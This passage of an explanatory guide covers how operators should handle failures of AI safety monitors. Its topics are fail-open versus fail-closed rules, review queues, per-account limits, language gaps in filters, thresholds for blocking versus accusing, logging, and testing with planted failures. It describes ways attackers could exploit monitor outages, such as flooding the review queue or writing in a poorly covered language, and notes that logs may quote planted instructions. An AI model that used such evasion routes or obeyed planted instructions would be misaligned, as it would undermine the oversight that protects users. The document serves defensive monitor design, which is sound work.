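Holding every file can shut down a service, though holding one causes little disruption. On 5 December 2025, a bug in the rules software of Cloudflare's firewall, which screens web traffic for attacks, made websites return errors for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it served. It planned to change critical systems so that they would respond to a corrupt configuration file by returning to a known good state or "pass traffic without scoring".

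In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished this work. Where possible, its systems now keep using the last configuration that worked. If they can't, they fail open or closed, whichever is less harmful for that service. For example, its machine-learning classifier for detecting bots now fails open as a last resort. A failed update to this classifier caused a major outage in November 2025. Google planned a similar change to the system that caused an outage of its cloud services in June 2025, according to an incident report that its customer Ventrata reposted.

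These companies have a good case, because a few extra bots do much less damage than taking a website offline. The operator of an AI monitor can also go back to the last model, prompt and parser that worked. Reusing an old verdict, by contrast, is safe only if both the content and the rules for judging it are unchanged. Claude Code, for example, denies an action if another program has altered it since the check.

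Failing open, or letting content through unchecked, is riskier if an attacker can cause the outage. Before doing so, the operator should trace the fault to their own system or provider, and then let through only content that can do little damage. Once the monitor is working again, they should check everything that got through.

### Reviewers' time and deliberate flooding

A service that makes 100,000 checks a day with a 1% failure rate has 1,000 failures a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 83 hours, the full working day of more than ten people. If the failure rate falls to 0.05%, the 50 remaining failures take about 4 hours. Fixing a parser may therefore save more money than any change to the review process.

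By the same arithmetic, an attacker who uploads 500 files that make the monitor fail creates 42 hours of review work with almost no effort. If the team can handle only 60 hours of review a day and ordinary failures already require 83, the queue was growing even before the attack.

Long queues may also make reviewers less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

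Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. Reviewers whose main job is to examine failed checks would probably do better. But if they caught only 13.6% of harmful items, holding everything for human review would cost about $94,400 in the example with the larger loss. That is only slightly less than the cost of letting everything through and far more than the cost of blocking everything.

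The best defence against flooding is to limit how many items from one source can wait in the review queue at once. If each account can have ten items waiting, the attacker's other 490 stay blocked and other customers' files move up. The operator can also put items with the highest p × L first. When the queue is full, the service must not release unchecked items, or attackers could use flooding to get malware through. An attacker with hundreds of accounts can get around the limit, so the operator may also have to group accounts that upload nearly identical files.

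Per-account limits do not help when one person's text stops another person's work. If text that triggers a safety filter gets into the conversation that Claude Code sends to its monitor, the filter will refuse every later check that includes that text. A user who pasted in a log full of attack commands could block their own agent this way. Anthropic advises switching to manual approval or starting a new conversation. The agent can still read files and edit them inside the project, because those actions do not need the monitor. Other services can limit the damage in the same way by holding only the action that needed a verdict and letting unrelated work continue.

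### People who have to wait more often

Holding all content that the monitor fails on affects some users much more than others. In the invented baseline used earlier, the monitor failed on 10% of Greek source code and 0.1% of English source code. A company that uploads 200 Greek files a day would have about 20 of them held daily, while a company that uploads 200 English files a day would have one held about every five days.

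Users have reported similar problems with real services. Yoshioka (2025) found that, even with the content filters turned off, a model on Microsoft's Azure service refused to respond to the Japanese word for a bean-filled pancake, but answered when part of the word was in a different Japanese script. Another Azure customer complained in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that the service blocked harmless phrases more often in French than in English. These are individual complaints without counts, but they fit the language gaps that Wuhrmann and colleagues measured. People who work with malware, infectious diseases or suicidal patients also have harmless text blocked or refused because of its subject.

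If the monitor often fails on a group's files, it is fairer and safer to give those files a second monitor that handles the language or subject well, and reviewers who can read them, than to exempt the group. The failures are weak evidence, but an exemption would leave the files unchecked whenever the monitor failed, and attackers could exploit it by writing in Greek. The operator should also measure how long each group waits, because an average across all users would hide a two-day delay that affects only a few Greek companies.

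### A lower standard for blocking than for blaming

An operator needs much less evidence to block one action than to accuse or penalise its author. The operator can hold a file knowing only that nobody has checked it and that it could do harm. Before accusing the uploader, they need to know that the content was meant to manipulate the monitor and that the uploader, rather than somebody else, was responsible. A monitor failure is direct evidence that the file went unchecked, but only weak evidence of who wrote the text or why.

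The costs of a mistake are also different. Suppose that suspending an account costs an innocent customer $5,000 and prevents a loss of $20,000 if the customer is guilty. If q is the chance of guilt, suspension is worthwhile only if:

q × $20,000 > (1 − q) × $5,000

This gives a threshold of 20% for suspending the account, 500 times the 0.04% needed to hold a file. In the earlier example, the chance of targeting after one failure was only 0.3%, so suspension would be a clear mistake. The threshold should arguably be higher than 20%, because most people think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to miss a guilty one, even when the financial costs are equal.

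Under automatic rules, failures can lead to accusations that nobody decided to make. If a service suspends any account with three failures in 20 files, and failures are independent, it will suspend about 32% of innocent customers who upload Greek code, compared with about one in a million of those who upload English code.

Developers of coding agents have started to separate monitor failures from judgements that an action is dangerous. Anthropic's auto mode pauses after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Earlier versions counted a safety filter's refusal as a denial and gave the agent the same message as for an action that the monitor had judged dangerous. Anthropic has since stopped counting these refusals and now tells the agent that the block is not a judgement that the action is unsafe. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar distinction in Codex, which reports timeouts separately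 from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove that an action is unsafe.

One objection to holding content is that repeated blocks amount to a penalty. A customer whose uploads are late every day may lose business, even though no one has accused them of anything. This is a good reason to put a time limit on each hold and let users ask for a review. It is also better to tell the user "We could not check this file" than "We blocked this file because it is dangerous", since the first is accurate after any failure and the operator can't yet support the second.

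### What to log

The log should record "no verdict" as a separate result, never as an "allow" or a "block". Otherwise nobody can calculate the failure rate or find the items that still need checking. "Suspicious" is also a poor label for an unexplained failure, because someone who reads it a month later may take it for a finding.

Besides the raw output and its code, the operator should save the time of each attempt and the versions of the model, prompt and parser. They should also record which account or website each part of the content came from, and save a hash of the exact content (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file). Later entries should show what the service did with the item, how long the hold lasted, and what the reviewer decided. The operator can use the reviewers' decisions to estimate p.

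Operators should check which blocked actions their software leaves out of its records. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lists the actions that auto mode has denied under "Recently denied", but not those it blocked because a filter refused the check or the reply was unreadable. Someone who counted only the listed actions would find none of these failures. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues track how often the monitor approves and rejects actions, how much delay it adds and how often users override it. An operator could also track the failure rate and the age of the oldest held item.

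Because the raw output may quote planted instructions, anyone who asks a language model to summarise the log should treat it as untrusted content.

### Testing the rule with planted failures

Code that handles failures rarely runs, so its mistakes can stay hidden. The bug behind Cloudflare's December outage had existed for years when it appeared, the first time engineers used an emergency switch to turn off a certain type of rule.

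An operator can test a monitor's failure rule without a hostile file by putting a small program between the monitor and the parser. On harmless test files, the program should replace the monitor's answer with each kind of failure in turn, including broken JSON, a refusal inside an apparently successful response, an empty score and no reply. It should also return a verdict in the wrong data type, such as the quoted number that the Triton AI example would mishandle. After each failure, the operator checks that the file stayed out, that the log gives the right reason and that the user received the right message.

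In these tests, covering different kinds of failure matters more than repeating one. Correctly holding 300 files after the same broken bracket shows very little about what the service will do after a timeout. As with the baseline, the operator should rerun the whole set after every change.

The reviewers need testing too. The operator can occasionally add a disarmed copy of a known harmful file to their queue and record how many they catch to get a value for r. Anthropic's experiment used a safe version of this method, in which approving the dangerous command never caused it to run. The operator should also warn the reviewers and then, during a quiet period, plant 1,000 failures within a few minutes to check whether the service still holds files when the queue is full.
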